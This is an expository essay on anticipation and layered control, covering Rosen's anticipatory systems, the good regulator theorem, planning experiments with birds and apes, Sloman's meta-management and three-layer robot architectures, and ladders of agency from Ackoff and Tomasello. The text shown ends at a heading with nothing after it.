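A model-based rat predicts what pressing a lever will bring and weighs the result by how much it values the food now. A climber who packs lunch on a full stomach also has to allow for an appetite she doesn't have yet. Most people would call her packing foresight, though a thrush also flies south before winter arrives, and some bacteria prepare for a lack of oxygen before they encounter it. The main candidates for what sets the climber apart are that she has a predictive model, that she can run it offline (when nothing around her prompts it), or that she acts for a need she doesn't yet feel.

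### Rosen's definition

In *Anticipatory Systems* (2012), drafted in 1979, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen first defined an anticipatory system as one in which "present change of state depends upon future circumstances" and not only on the present and past. Taken literally, this puts causes after their effects, and Rosen noted that scientists had routinely excluded such systems for that reason. His working definition instead describes a system that contains a predictive model of itself or its surroundings and uses the model's predictions about a later time to control what it does now. All the causes then lie in the present, because the prediction exists now whether or not the predicted event happens.

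The model has to run faster than the system it models, because a prediction is useful only before the event. It doesn't have to be accurate, because Rosen was interested in how having any model, good or bad, changes a system's behavior. He thought that much of biological behavior, perhaps most of it, is model-based in this sense, from molecules to whole animals. Minch, who reviewed the book as a graduate student in 1986, wrote that reactive control, or ordinary feedback, corrects a deviation that already exists, while anticipatory control prevents a predicted one.

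### A pathway that acts early

One of Rosen's examples was a chain of chemical reactions in which an early substance adjusts a later enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction. This is a form of feedforward control, which responds to a disturbance before it affects the controlled quantity. *Feed-forward activation in a theoretical first-order biochemical pathway* (1996) analyzes a chain of this kind, in which three enzymes convert A0 to A1, A1 to A2, and A2 to A3. The environment sets the amount of A0, and A0 adjusts the third enzyme, E3, so that A2 stays at a fixed level.

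In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the cell needs 20 units of A2. Each minute 10 units of A0 arrive, and they become A2 a minute later. E3 removes half of the A2 present at the start of each minute, which is also 10 units, so the level stays at 20. In minute 1 the supply of A0 drops to 5 units, and this smaller batch becomes A2 in minute 2.

| What sets the fraction of A2 that E3 removes | A2 after minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
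|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it is always 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| Feedback: 0.5 + 0.05 × (A2 − 20) | 20 | 15 | 16.3 | 16.2 |
| Feedforward: last minute's A0 ÷ 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Feedforward without the delay: this minute's A0 ÷ 20 | 25 | 23.8 | 22.8 | 22.1 |

With feedback, E3 slows down only after A2 has fallen, and under this simple rule A2 never fully recovers. With feedforward, E3 slows in the same minute as the smaller batch arrives, which prevents the shortage. In the last row, E3 responds to A0 immediately, so it slows a minute too soon and A2 piles up.

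Feedforward has a weakness that the table doesn't show. Suppose another reaction starts using up half of the A1, so that only 2.5 units a minute become A2. Because the supply of A0 is still 5, E3 keeps removing a quarter of the A2 each minute, and the level sinks toward 10. The feedback rule responds to the fall itself and would hold the level near 13.7. *Feedforward activation in metabolic systems* describes one class of enzymes that an activator speeds up by making them bind their raw material more readily. These enzymes have a further limit, because the activator makes no difference once there is enough raw material to keep them fully occupied.

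The successful rule's divisor of 20 matches the level the cell needs, and its one-minute delay matches the time A0 takes to become A2. For Rosen, this is enough for the rule to contain a model of the pathway and for the present amount of A0 to serve as a prediction about A2. But the cell does no calculation apart from the reaction itself, and it can use the match only to adjust E3.

### Must good control contain a model?

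In a well-known paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that every successful controller has a model, whether or not anyone can see it. They used a cow to show the advantage of feedforward, which they called cause-controlled regulation. A center in the cow's brain triggers more heat production only after the blood has cooled. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its blood temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby regarded the first method, control by error, as a primitive one that animals keep in reserve.

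Their theorem concerns a regulator that chooses an act R in response to the state S of some system. S and R together produce an outcome Z, and the probabilities of the states are fixed. Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable it is, is as low as possible. The theorem states that the simplest of the most successful regulators follows a mapping

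h: S → R

which assigns one act to each state. They called such a regulator a model of the system.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes does one thing and sometimes another, and that the two acts lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by shifting toward the act whose outcome is already more common, so it isn't one of the best regulators. In each state, then, all the acts that one of the best regulators uses must lead to the same outcome, so it could use just one of them without making the outcome less predictable.

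Suppose a device senses the weather and keeps a house at 20 degrees by heating on cold days and cooling on hot ones. On mild days, the house stays at 20 whether the device does nothing or runs a fan. A device that chooses between these two acts at random does as well as one that always does nothing, but its acts are not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that such regulators exist and called them "unnecessarily complex", so even on their own terms the title of their paper claims too much.

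Their notion of a model is also very weak. A cellar with thick walls might stay at 12 degrees in any weather, as long as nobody runs a heater in it. The best regulator for the cellar therefore leaves the heater off whatever the weather. Always doing the same thing is still a mapping from weather to acts, so the switched-off heater counts as a model of the weather. Low entropy also isn't the same as a good result, since a house that is always at 5 degrees is as predictable as one that is always at 20.

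John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), argues that the claim is false if making a model has its usual sense of reconstructing a system's variables from information about them. He then considers a harder problem, in which the regulator has to condense its observations before it knows its task. For example, the device in the house might have to store a note about the weather before anyone tells it whether to heat the rooms or water the garden. It can't store just "heat", because it has to keep information that would serve either purpose. Such a note is much closer to a model that a system can consult.

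In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the good regulator theorem that covers all good regulators, including ones that can't fully observe their surroundings. On their account, an observer attributes a model to the regulator, and the attribution is valid if the attributed beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and senses.

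Even a thermostat can meet this requirement. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 and off at 21, and otherwise leaves it as it is. Once the room is in this range, the heater is on only at 19 or 20, and off only at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20. If a minute of heating brings a reading of 21, someone with that belief would conclude that the room had been at 20 and is now at 21. The thermostat switches to "off", which stands for the vaguer but still correct belief that the room is at 20 or 21. Virgo and colleagues allow this loss of precision, since a regulator may forget.

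They point out that even a doorstop passes. It has only one state, so the observer assigns it one unchanging belief, that the door is where the doorstop keeps it. They call this interpretation trivial and compare it with a detective, whose beliefs must change in complicated ways as clues come in. They also insist that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system.

So good control doesn't require a model in any sense that would distinguish the climber from a thermostat. For artificial neural networks, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) dismisses the 1970 theorem for a different reason, that its premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings. Brains may still have models, but showing that a creature has one takes evidence beyond its success.

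### Bacteria that prepare for the next change

When *E. coli* enters a mammal's gut, it gets warmer and soon afterwards runs short of oxygen. Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues found in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (2008) that warming alone changes the activity of the bacterium's genes in much the same way as a loss of oxygen does. When they grew the bacteria in conditions that broke the usual link between temperature and oxygen, the two responses became separate within a short period of laboratory evolution. This suggests that the shared response was not just an unavoidable side effect of chemistry, which should have been harder to change.

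In *Adaptive Prediction of Environmental Changes by Microorganisms* (2009), Amir Mitchell and colleagues studied how *E. coli* responds to lactose and maltose, which it encounters in that order in the gut. Lactose switches on genes for using maltose, but maltose doesn't switch on the genes for lactose. This asymmetry is evidence against a general response to sugar. Early exposure to lactose also helped the bacteria grow when maltose arrived. Strains that had evolved for many generations with lactose but no maltose lost the early response, presumably because preparing for maltose had a downside and no longer any benefit.

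These bacteria anticipate, because they change in a way that helps with an event that hasn't happened yet. Tagkopoulos and colleagues describe the networks behind this as internal models, and Rosen's definition seems to allow this description. But a single bacterium can use the fact that maltose follows lactose only to switch on the genes for using maltose. If an experimenter stops supplying maltose, the bacterium will go on preparing for it, and only its descendants may stop. So anticipation requires a reliable sequence in the environment and some process that links the early event to a response suited to the later one, but it doesn't require a model that the system can consult.

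The bacteria also raise a difficulty for the fourth of the five questions, whether a system acts now for something it only expects. The bacterium is a harder case than the heater on a timer because it detects the lactose itself, although natural selection supplied the link between lactose and maltose. If we count this as expecting, the bacterium passes the fourth question without passing the second or third, since its response doesn't depend on the results of its own past acts or on any value it places on maltose. If we don't, a system has to work out what will happen, and not only prepare for it, to pass the fourth question.

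### Four kinds of anticipation

In *Internal Models and Anticipations in Adaptive Learning Systems* (2003), Martin Butz, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre Gérard sorted anticipatory behavior by what a system predicts and how the prediction affects what the system does. They were writing about artificial creatures, but the categories also apply to animals.

| Kind | What the system predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
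| Implicit | Nothing, but its design suits what usually comes next | *E. coli* switching on maltose genes |
| Payoff | How much reward an act will bring | A rat pressing a lever because of its stored value |
| Sensory | What it will perceive, which changes how it perceives | A man meeting a friend in a red coat notices red coats first |
| State | What situation will follow, which changes what it does | A woman who foresees a traffic jam and takes the ring road |

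Rosen's pathway belongs with the bacteria in the implicit class, although he regarded it as a system with a model. The cat in the 1943 example, which runs to where the mouse will be, belongs to the implicit class if it holds a steady bearing and to the state class if it works out the meeting point. Payoff anticipation corresponds to model-free control, and model-based control requires state anticipation. The scheme is less helpful for a learner with a successor representation, which predicts later situations but not the steps in between.

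Experiments on planning in animals aim to show state anticipation. The main difficulty is ruling out payoff anticipation, because a stored value can make an animal appear to plan.

### Breakfast, tools and tokens

Norbert Bischof, Doris Bischof-Köhler and Wolfgang Köhler each suggested that animals other than humans can't act for a need they don't currently have. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis later named this the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. A hungry chimpanzee may go to some trouble to get food, but under this hypothesis it won't collect food now to satisfy tomorrow's hunger.

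Western scrub-jays were an obvious species to test because they hide food and come back for it. In *Planning for the Future by Western Scrub-Jays* (2007), Caroline Raby and colleagues shut each bird in one of two rooms on alternate mornings. The birds always got breakfast in one room and never in the other. After three mornings in each, they unexpectedly got whole pine nuts one evening and could hide them in trays in either room. They hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, the birds got peanuts in one room and dog kibble in the other, and they tended to hide each food in the room where they hadn't been getting it. Since the jays hadn't had a chance to hide food in those rooms before, past rewards for hiding it there can't explain the choice.

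A simpler explanation is that the jays might tend to hide more of a food wherever they have found less of it, without imagining the next morning. Piero Amodio and colleagues, in *Testing Two Competing Hypotheses for Eurasian Jays' Caching for the Future* (2021), designed a test in which this tendency and real planning would produce different patterns. In two experiments, Eurasian jays showed neither pattern and spread their food evenly among the available places. The study used a different species and a more complicated task, so it doesn't refute the 2007 result, but it leaves that result with less support than its fame suggests.

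Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton (2007) tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly, in *Western Scrub-Jays Anticipate Future Needs Independently of Their Current Motivational State*. They fed jays one food until the birds were tired of it, then let them hide that food and another. Before the birds could recover their stores, the researchers fed some of them the second food, so that those jays would want the first. These jays came to hide more of the first food, but only after they had been through the procedure. They may therefore have learned from results, since a jay that enjoys finding a food it hid has a reason, in stored value, to hide it again.

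Tests of planning with tools avoid the worry that hiding food is a specialized instinct. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call found that bonobos and orangutans chose and kept a suitable tool more often than expected by chance, for use an hour later and, in another experiment, 14 hours later. In *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering* (2017), Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath describe a similar study with five ravens. The ravens learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it. Later, the experimenters showed them the box when they had no stone, then took it away. When the ravens were then offered a tray of objects, they chose the stone about four times in five and usually used it when the box came back. They did about as well with a token they could trade for food, and they still succeeded after 17 hours. They also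 tended to choose the tool over a small piece of food they could eat at once.

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected, in *Flexible Planning in Ravens?* (2017), that the ravens had already learned to connect the stone and the token with food, while the other objects on the tray had never brought them anything. A raven could choose correctly by taking whichever object had brought food before. Johan Lind, in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?* (2018), tested this idea by simulating both the ape and the raven studies. In his model an object gains value from the reward that follows its use, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. If dropping the stone has repeatedly brought a treat worth 1, the stone's own value might rise to 0.9. The simulated raven will then pass up a snack worth 0.3 to take the stone, without anticipating the box. The simulations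 reproduced the main patterns in both studies, so these experiments can't rule out that ravens and apes choose this way, though the simulations don't prove that they do.

Two of the critics, Taylor and Suddendorf, helped run a stricter test. In *New Caledonian Crows Plan for Specific Future Tool Use* (2020), Markus Boeckle and colleagues showed crows a baited device, offered them five objects five minutes later, and returned the device ten minutes after that. The objects included tools that had worked on other devices and a small piece of food. The crows chose the right tool for the device they had seen. A general preference for tools that had worked before can't explain this, but the crows could still have learned a separate rule for each device, so that recently seeing a device made its tool attractive. The crows also presumably wanted the food throughout, so the study didn't test whether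 they can plan for a need they don't yet have.

Simple learning can also account for much of the evidence from food-hiding birds. Johanni Brea, Nicola Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner built a model with hunger, learning from reward and a memory for what the bird hid, where and when, but no way of imagining the future. In *Computational Models of Episodic-Like Memory in Food-Caching Birds* (2023), they report that it could explain the results of 28 experiments. Clayton's involvement matters because she had worked on both of the 2007 jay studies.

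### Which criterion for foresight holds up

Having a predictive model is too weak a criterion for foresight. Bacteria meet it on Rosen's definition, and even a doorstop would meet it if an observer could supply the model.

Acting for a need not yet felt is neither sufficient nor necessary for foresight. A young squirrel buries nuts before its first winter, so it can't be recalling what winter was like. A hungry woman who plans tonight's dinner is using foresight, though she already feels the need. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, that only humans can act for needs they don't currently feel, is still useful to experimenters because an animal that prepares for such a need can't simply be following its present appetite. But experimenters also have to rule out inherited routines and learning from earlier rewards.

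The most defensible criterion for foresight is that the creature can run a model offline to choose what to do now. The climber and the hungry woman meet this criterion, but the bacterium and the squirrel do not. The Dyna rat also fails it, because it runs a model offline only to update a stored value.

Experimenters can't observe a model running, so the criterion needs an indirect test. A crow might learn in one place that a hook opens a certain box, and in another place, with no tools present, that a blue light in the evening means the box will appear the next morning. One evening the light comes on, and the crow can choose between a hook and a stick that have earned it equal amounts of food on different boxes. Nobody has rewarded it for choosing the hook after seeing the light. If most crows take the hook on their first try, stored values and a rule for each device would be poor explanations,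 because the crows would have had to combine two facts they had learned separately.

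## Reactive, deliberative and self-monitoring control

A creature that uses an internal model to plan usually has to do other things at the same time. A climber on the stairs working out how much food to pack still has to keep her balance, and she should stop planning if she smells smoke. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, classifies control systems by how they organize such processes, including which run at the same time and which can interrupt or change others.

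### Three layers and an alarm

*Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (Sloman, 1998) describes an agent with many changing motives in a world it can only partly predict. The agent has three layers of control, all active at once.

The reactive layer responds directly to what it detects. It can be complicated, and learning can change it, but it doesn't construct possible actions and compare them. A blink and an overtrained rat's lever press are both reactive.

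The deliberative layer represents actions the agent hasn't performed, predicts where they would lead, and chooses among them. Model-based planning is deliberative in this sense.

Some systems fall between reactive and deliberative ones. Suppose an animal sees food next to a resting predator. The food triggers approach, the predator triggers flight, and each response suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. Sloman calls such a system proto-deliberative. Two actions are active and the animal performs only one, which resembles choosing, but it doesn't represent the consequences of either. It couldn't come up with a third option, such as waiting behind a bush until the predator leaves. A fully deliberative system can construct options that nothing in front of it has triggered, including sequences of several steps.

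The third layer, meta-management, monitors and redirects the process by which an agent manages its goals, deciding which to pursue, when and how. The term comes from Luc Beaudoin's 1994 doctoral thesis. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, prefers it to "metacognition" because it suggests control as well as monitoring. He also argues for such a layer on engineering grounds. A single mechanism that copes with every situation would be very complex, so it is often simpler to build several modules for different situations and another that detects when to switch between them.

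Deliberation is slow and may not respond to danger in time. If one central controller decides what to attend to, the agent may fail to notice a threat, according to *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*. Sloman therefore adds alarm mechanisms, which are always on and can quickly change what many other parts are doing, for example by making an animal freeze or flee. They must rely on fast pattern recognition, so they sometimes respond to harmless things and miss dangerous ones. Training can reduce both kinds of error, and meta-management can adjust how easily an alarm interrupts other processes. Either change could explain why a learner driver stops flinching at every passing truck.

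### A cup, a child and a loop

Suppose a household robot is carrying a full cup of tea to the living room. In its reactive layer, a feedback loop turns the wrist whenever the cup tips. Its deliberative layer chose the route through the hall because the one through the dining room is longer.

When a child runs out of a doorway, an alarm mechanism detects something small and fast close ahead and stops the wheels before the deliberative layer has identified it. The mechanism would respond the same way to a beach ball. The wrist loop keeps running during the stop, which helps because sudden braking makes the tea slosh.

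The plan assumed that the hall was clear, so the deliberative layer drops it and compares waiting, squeezing past, and taking the longer route through the dining room. It picks the dining room. The child, who thinks this is a game, runs around and gets there first. The robot switches to the hall, and the child runs back. Each plan is the best available when the robot makes it, so a layer that only compares routes detects no problem, and the robot could keep switching until the tea is cold.

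The meta-management layer instead uses a record of the planning itself. The robot has made five plans in three minutes and is no closer to the living room, so the layer can stop the planner from comparing routes and give it another problem, such as how to get the child to stay in one place. It could also suspend the delivery.

A counter that canceled the delivery after five failed plans would also end the loop. Although it would monitor a deliberative process, the counter would be reactive, because it would respond in a fixed way without comparing alternatives. The label "meta-management" covers both this counter and a layer that reasons about what has gone wrong, even though the two differ about as much as a thermostat and a planner.

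### Robots built in layers

Roboticists adopted layered control because earlier robots were too slow. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the standard design of the early 1980s as sense-plan-act, in which the robot built a model of the world from its sensors, used the model to make a plan, and then carried out the plan. Often the world had changed by the time the plan was ready, or one step went wrong and the robot performed the remaining steps in the wrong place, so researchers had to run after it to press the emergency stop.

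In 1986 Rodney Brooks proposed subsumption, which builds a robot's control system in layers, starting with simple behaviors. Each layer is a network of small finite-state machines that links sensors to motors for one task, such as avoiding obstacles. A higher layer takes over by replacing a signal in a lower one, as when a layer for wandering substitutes its own heading. The robot has no central model or plan. It senses its surroundings again whenever it needs information, so it has no stored description to go out of date.

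By Gat's account, subsumption robots were soon driving quickly around the lab without collisions while planning robots were still computing. The most ambitious, Herbert, looked for soda cans in an office and brought them back, but there is no record that it ever completed the whole task without a flaw. When Gat wrote, no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried the method, blamed the way higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones. A small change at the bottom could therefore force them to redesign the whole controller. They also found that higher layers should not always override lower ones.

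Two robots from around 1990, Tooth and Rocky III, also had layers, but their upper layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results. In many dozens of trials, the robots reliably found small objects, picked them up and took them back to a base. However, changing their task required rewriting the program.

Several groups then arrived separately at a design with three components:

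- The controller runs fast feedback loops and keeps almost no record of the past.
- The sequencer chooses which loops to run, using memory of what has happened so far.
- The deliberator does slow computations such as planning, which involve predictions.

According to Gat, the architecture has three layers because stored information can go wrong in different ways. A memory may be out of date and a prediction may be wrong, so it helps to keep both out of the loops that prevent collisions. He also wants the controller to "fail cognizantly", meaning it should detect its own failures so that other components can respond.

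Gat's robot Alfred competed in a 1993 contest to deliver coffee in a maze. Alfred had a map but not its starting position. It found a wall and followed it, recording the turns, until the deliberator found only one place on the map that matched them. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although a person had to tell it when it was near the coffeepot, which it couldn't detect. Gat describes its planning as trivial exhaustive search and counts this in the design's favor, because the sequencer made such simple planning sufficient.

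*Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) gives the fullest account of such robots in use. In this architecture, the reactive layer repeats its cycle in milliseconds, the sequencer in tenths of a second, and the planner in seconds to tens of seconds. A child running at 2 m/s covers 2 cm in 10 milliseconds but 10 m in five seconds, so a robot that had to finish a planning cycle before braking could hit her.

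Bonasso and colleagues also describe how the layers divide the handling of failures. In a simulation of a robot repairing a space station, users could break the robot's arms or the points where it attached itself. If an attachment point failed, the sequencer picked another from a list, and the planner adjusted the later schedule. Sometimes the new point also suited the next job, so the planner left out a move. After enough breakdowns, the planner abandoned the plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

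Several of their robots worked without the planner. One used the lower two layers to search a laboratory for people in shirts of particular colors, for 30 or 40 minutes at a time. When the researchers flashed a color and hid it again, the robot stopped, investigated, and resumed its search. Another, Chip, picked up hundreds of pieces of trash over many trials. These robots support part of Brooks's view, since their complex and persistent behavior needed no planning. The planner was useful when one choice affected later ones, as when the space-station robot changed its schedule. All these reports come from researchers describing their own robots, and nobody ran the rival designs on the same task under the same conditions. They are therefore stronger evidence that the three-layer design works than that it is the best one.

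The roboticists' three layers differ from Sloman's. Both the controller and the sequencer are mostly reactive by his definition, because a sequencer selects from stored methods. Nothing in Gat's scheme monitors the deliberator, so a three-layer robot could chase the child back and forth like the robot with the tea. Bonasso and colleagues mention an architecture closer to meta-management, Guardian, which monitored intensive-care patients and could reason about how to adjust its own performance to the situation. Bonasso's group decided against this kind of reasoning and kept all their layers running all the time.

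### Where the goal is kept

The robot Alfred avoided collisions and delivered coffee. An observer could reasonably call both of these goals, but they were in different parts of the robot.

| Form of the goal | Example | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Wired-in threshold | Alfred stops if an obstacle is inside a fixed zone | A programmer edits the rule |
| Represented target | Alfred searches its map for a route to the delivery point | Someone names another place, and the same planner finds a route there |
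| Object of review | The tea robot considers whether to go on with the delivery | The robot drops, postpones or replaces the goal |

The delivery point is closer to the working definition of a want than the stopping zone is, because it worked together with what Alfred took to be true about the maze. Alfred would have taken a different route to the same place if its map had been different, and could have used the same map to reach a different destination. The stopping rule works alone, producing the same response whether Alfred is delivering coffee or lost, and nothing in the controller represents a collision as something to avoid.

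It can be misleading to ask what a robot wants without saying which part of it produces the behavior. If the tea robot stops for the child only because a sensor reading crosses a threshold, its stopping is no reason to say that it wants her to be safe. There is a better case for saying so if its planner also rejects routes on which it predicts it would knock her over. The two kinds of robot may behave the same until the child is around a corner, where the sensor can't detect her.

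This doesn't settle whether Alfred wanted to deliver the coffee. A thermostat's setting is also separate from its reading of the room, and although the setting combines with very little, one could see this as a small amount of what Alfred had. Wanting something also doesn't require reviewing that want, since a dog can want its dinner without considering whether dinner is a good thing to want.

### Second-order desires

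The second-order desires that Frankfurt used to explain what makes someone a person seem to belong in the top layer. In 1971 he compared two drug addicts who both want the drug and also want to stop taking it. One wants the desire to stop to be the one that moves him, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition, and he feels defeated by his craving when he takes the drug anyway. The other addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire wins.

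A system can have meta-management without second-order volitions. The tea robot can suspend its delivery because the planning is getting nowhere, as it would with any goal that took too much time, without objecting to having the goal. So a system that monitors and redirects itself may still be a wanton. A system with second-order volitions may also be bad at managing itself, like the unwilling addict, who objects to his craving but can't control it. For the fifth question, whether a system can examine and change what it pursues, it matters whether it changes a goal only when the goal gets in the way of others, or also because it doesn't want to be moved by it.

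The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is only another desire, so its higher position can't explain why it, rather than a first-order desire, is what the person really wants. Adding a third-order desire to back it raises the same question. A control architecture with extra layers has the same problem. Sloman notes that in principle any number of controllers could be stacked above one another, though practical limits would stop the series somewhere.

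The top layer can also be wrong about the layers below. Sloman treats introspection as a kind of perception, which can go wrong like any other. He compares the claim that we can't be mistaken about how things seem to us with the claim that "a voltmeter cannot be mistaken about what voltage it reports". The voltmeter claim is true but trivial, because the voltage in the circuit may still be different. A monitor in the tea robot might record "delivering tea" as the current goal while the planner was working only on avoiding the child. A language model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong in a similar way.

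### Grades or parts

If the layers were grades, anything with a higher layer would have all the lower ones. Sense-plan-act robots had planning with very little direct reaction, which shows that deliberation can exist without much of the layer that is supposed to lie beneath it. The space-station robot had planning with no separate monitor of the planner. Neither example rules out an ordering in living things, since a robot's designer can choose which layers to include.

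Monitoring can also exist without deliberation. When Alfred was exploring and an obstacle blocked its way with no clear side to turn to, it turned a little one way and then the other, widening the turns until it could drive forward some distance. This fixed routine kept it from repeating the same failed move forever, without any planning. Sloman describes a more elaborate case from Catriona Kennedy's doctoral work, in which several software monitors check an operating system for intruders and also check themselves and each other. After training, a monitor that detects an anomaly restores the original code of the damaged part, so an intruder would have to disable all the monitors at once. The monitors don't compare possible actions in advance, and none ranks above the others. Sloman suggests that this design might be useful but doesn't claim that it occurs in nature.

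None of this is meta-management in Beaudoin's sense, because there is no deliberation to manage. But managing deliberation requires deliberation, so the order of the two follows from his definition and no experiment is needed to establish it.

The stronger case for grades is historical. Sloman thinks that reactive mechanisms evolved first and meta-management last, and that in humans the higher layers develop over many years. He presents the evolutionary account as partly speculative. Even if it is right, the order in which the layers appeared doesn't rank the behavior they produce. A person whose plan is going smoothly may be relying on one layer or all three.

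Sloman's framework treats the layers as types of component. In *The architectural basis of affective states and processes*, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz (2005) recommend it as a general way of describing an architecture's components and what they do while running together. In a paper from the 1990s, Sloman writes that no single design is optimal, as the diversity of living things shows. Ortony, Norman and Revelle, who were interested in emotion, divide the layers differently. They put approach, avoidance and interruption on a reactive level and well-learned behavior on a separate routine level above it, whereas in Sloman's scheme a startle and a practiced skill can both be reactive.

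Robots with the same three components may differ in which component controls the others. In Bonasso and colleagues' design, the planner makes a plan and passes its tasks to the sequencer. In ATLANTIS, Gat's version, the sequencer runs the robot and queries the planner when needed, so the planner, which looks furthest ahead, is controlled by the component below it.

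## Later ladders, and whether a ladder is the right shape

Sloman's three layers are parts of one system, and a robot's designer can leave any of them out. Three other schemes, from management, psychology and biology, rank whole systems, from thermostats or lizards up to people. They divide the levels differently, but a ladder may be the wrong shape for all three, because most of the things they rank are products of evolution, which branches.

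### Choosing means and choosing ends

The management scientist Russell Ackoff and the psychologist Fred Emery published *On Purposeful Systems* in 1972. According to its publisher, Routledge, the book starts from mechanism and derives function, choice, goal-seeking and purposefulness in turn. Ackoff's *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (1971) had already defined the types of system they had in mind.

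His definitions depend on a distinction between reacting and responding. A system reacts if another event is sufficient to change it, as turning a switch is sufficient to light a lamp. It responds if the other event is necessary for the change but not sufficient. A woman who turns on the lamp because it is getting dark is responding, since the darkness prompted her but she could have sat in the dark.

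| Type of system | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | React in one fixed way to each event, so that the various reactions produce the same state | Heating with a thermostat |
| Goal-seeking | Try different things in an unchanged situation until it produces a particular state | An electronic rat that solves mazes |
| Multi-goal-seeking | Seek different goals, depending on the state it starts in | A computer that plays tic-tac-toe or checkers, as instructed |
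| Purposive | The same, where the goals have something in common | The same computer, since its goals are all wins |
| Purposeful | Change its goal while conditions stay the same | A human being |
| Ideal-seeking | After reaching one goal, choose another that is closer to an unreachable ideal | Someone who keeps reducing errors of observation |

Ackoff places the thermostat below goal-seeking because it can't choose what to do and so can't improve with experience. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have classed it as teleological. The compass needle that Taylor used against the 1943 paper is on the same rung as the thermostat, because it points north in many different surroundings.

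The electronic rat shows how fragile the distinction is. When it hits a wall, it turns right. If that way is blocked, it tries the opposite direction, and if that fails, it goes back. Ackoff counts this as choice because the rat does different things in the same maze. But the rat must have some internal record of the walls it has just hit, and once an observer includes that record in the rat's state, each turn is as fixed as the thermostat's response. Ackoff accepted that what counts as a system depends partly on the researcher's interests, which makes it hard to treat choice as a fact about the rat. The same difficulty arises for the person at the top of the ladder, whose internal state is never quite the same twice.

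Randomness causes the opposite problem. Suppose the computer flips a coin to decide which game to play. It now pursues different goals under the same conditions, so it seems to qualify as purposeful and therefore, according to Ackoff, "displays will". He can't reply that the computer doesn't care which game it plays, because he defines the relative value of an outcome as the probability that the system will produce it when every outcome is available for certain. By that definition, the computer values each game at 0.5.

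Still, Ackoff's scheme separates choosing a way to reach a goal from choosing the goal, a distinction missing from the 1943 classification. For a student who plans to graduate, graduation is an objective in his terms, and passing each year is a goal on the way to it. He thinks only purposeful systems can pursue objectives, because doing so requires replacing one goal with the next. His definition of an ideal-seeking system does not require it to question its ideal.

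### From lizards to people

In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes four types of agency, which he thinks emerged in order among the ancestors of humans. He starts from the idea that nature can't prepare an organism for every situation it might meet. Some organisms therefore work as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to reach them, and monitor what they do. Even the lowest type of agent must therefore do more than a thermostat. Spinuzzi (2023) quotes Tomasello as calling agency "the dividing line between biological and psychological approaches to behavior".

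Goal-directed agency comes first, in early vertebrates, followed by intentional agency in early mammals, rational agency in early apes, and socially normative agency in early humans. Econlib's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains* explains these steps, in order, as setting goals rather than merely reacting, changing strategies for reaching them, predicting what other animals will do from one's own tendencies, and working with others toward a joint goal. Living animals stand in for these extinct ancestors. The emptywheel blog post *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution* uses lizards to represent the first type, squirrels the second, and great apes the third, with the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* representing animals with no agency.

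Tomasello's evidence for the last step compares chimpanzees with children. When chimpanzees hunt monkeys, one starts the chase and others join in, as emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* recounts. If they catch a monkey, each grabs what it can, whether or not it took part in the hunt. Children as young as three agree to work together on a task that needs two people. Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and colleagues tested how partners share the rewards in *Collaboration Encourages Equal Sharing in Children but Not in Chimpanzees* (2011). Three-year-olds shared rewards much more equally when they had worked together for them than when they had worked side by side or simply found them. Chimpanzees let a partner have food about equally often whether or not the two had collaborated. This is good evidence that the two species treat partners differently, but it doesn't show that a person working alone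 plans better than a chimpanzee working alone.

Critics have questioned where the ladder starts. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* accepts the idea of levels but sees no reason to start with reptiles, since many fish and some invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. *C. elegans* also raises doubts about this starting point. The worm has only 302 neurons, but Godfrey-Smith cites evidence that it can learn by classical conditioning and avoids food that has made it sick. Tomasello could reply that the worm doesn't make informed decisions, but he would then need a test for such decisions that lizards pass and worms fail.

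Another criticism concerns social life. *Zhuangzi and collaboration in animals* points out that snakes seek company, prefer larger groups and associate with particular individuals, which is hard to reconcile with an account in which sophisticated sociality comes last. This objection is weaker, because a snake can prefer certain companions without sharing a goal with them.

### Ranking by means of influence

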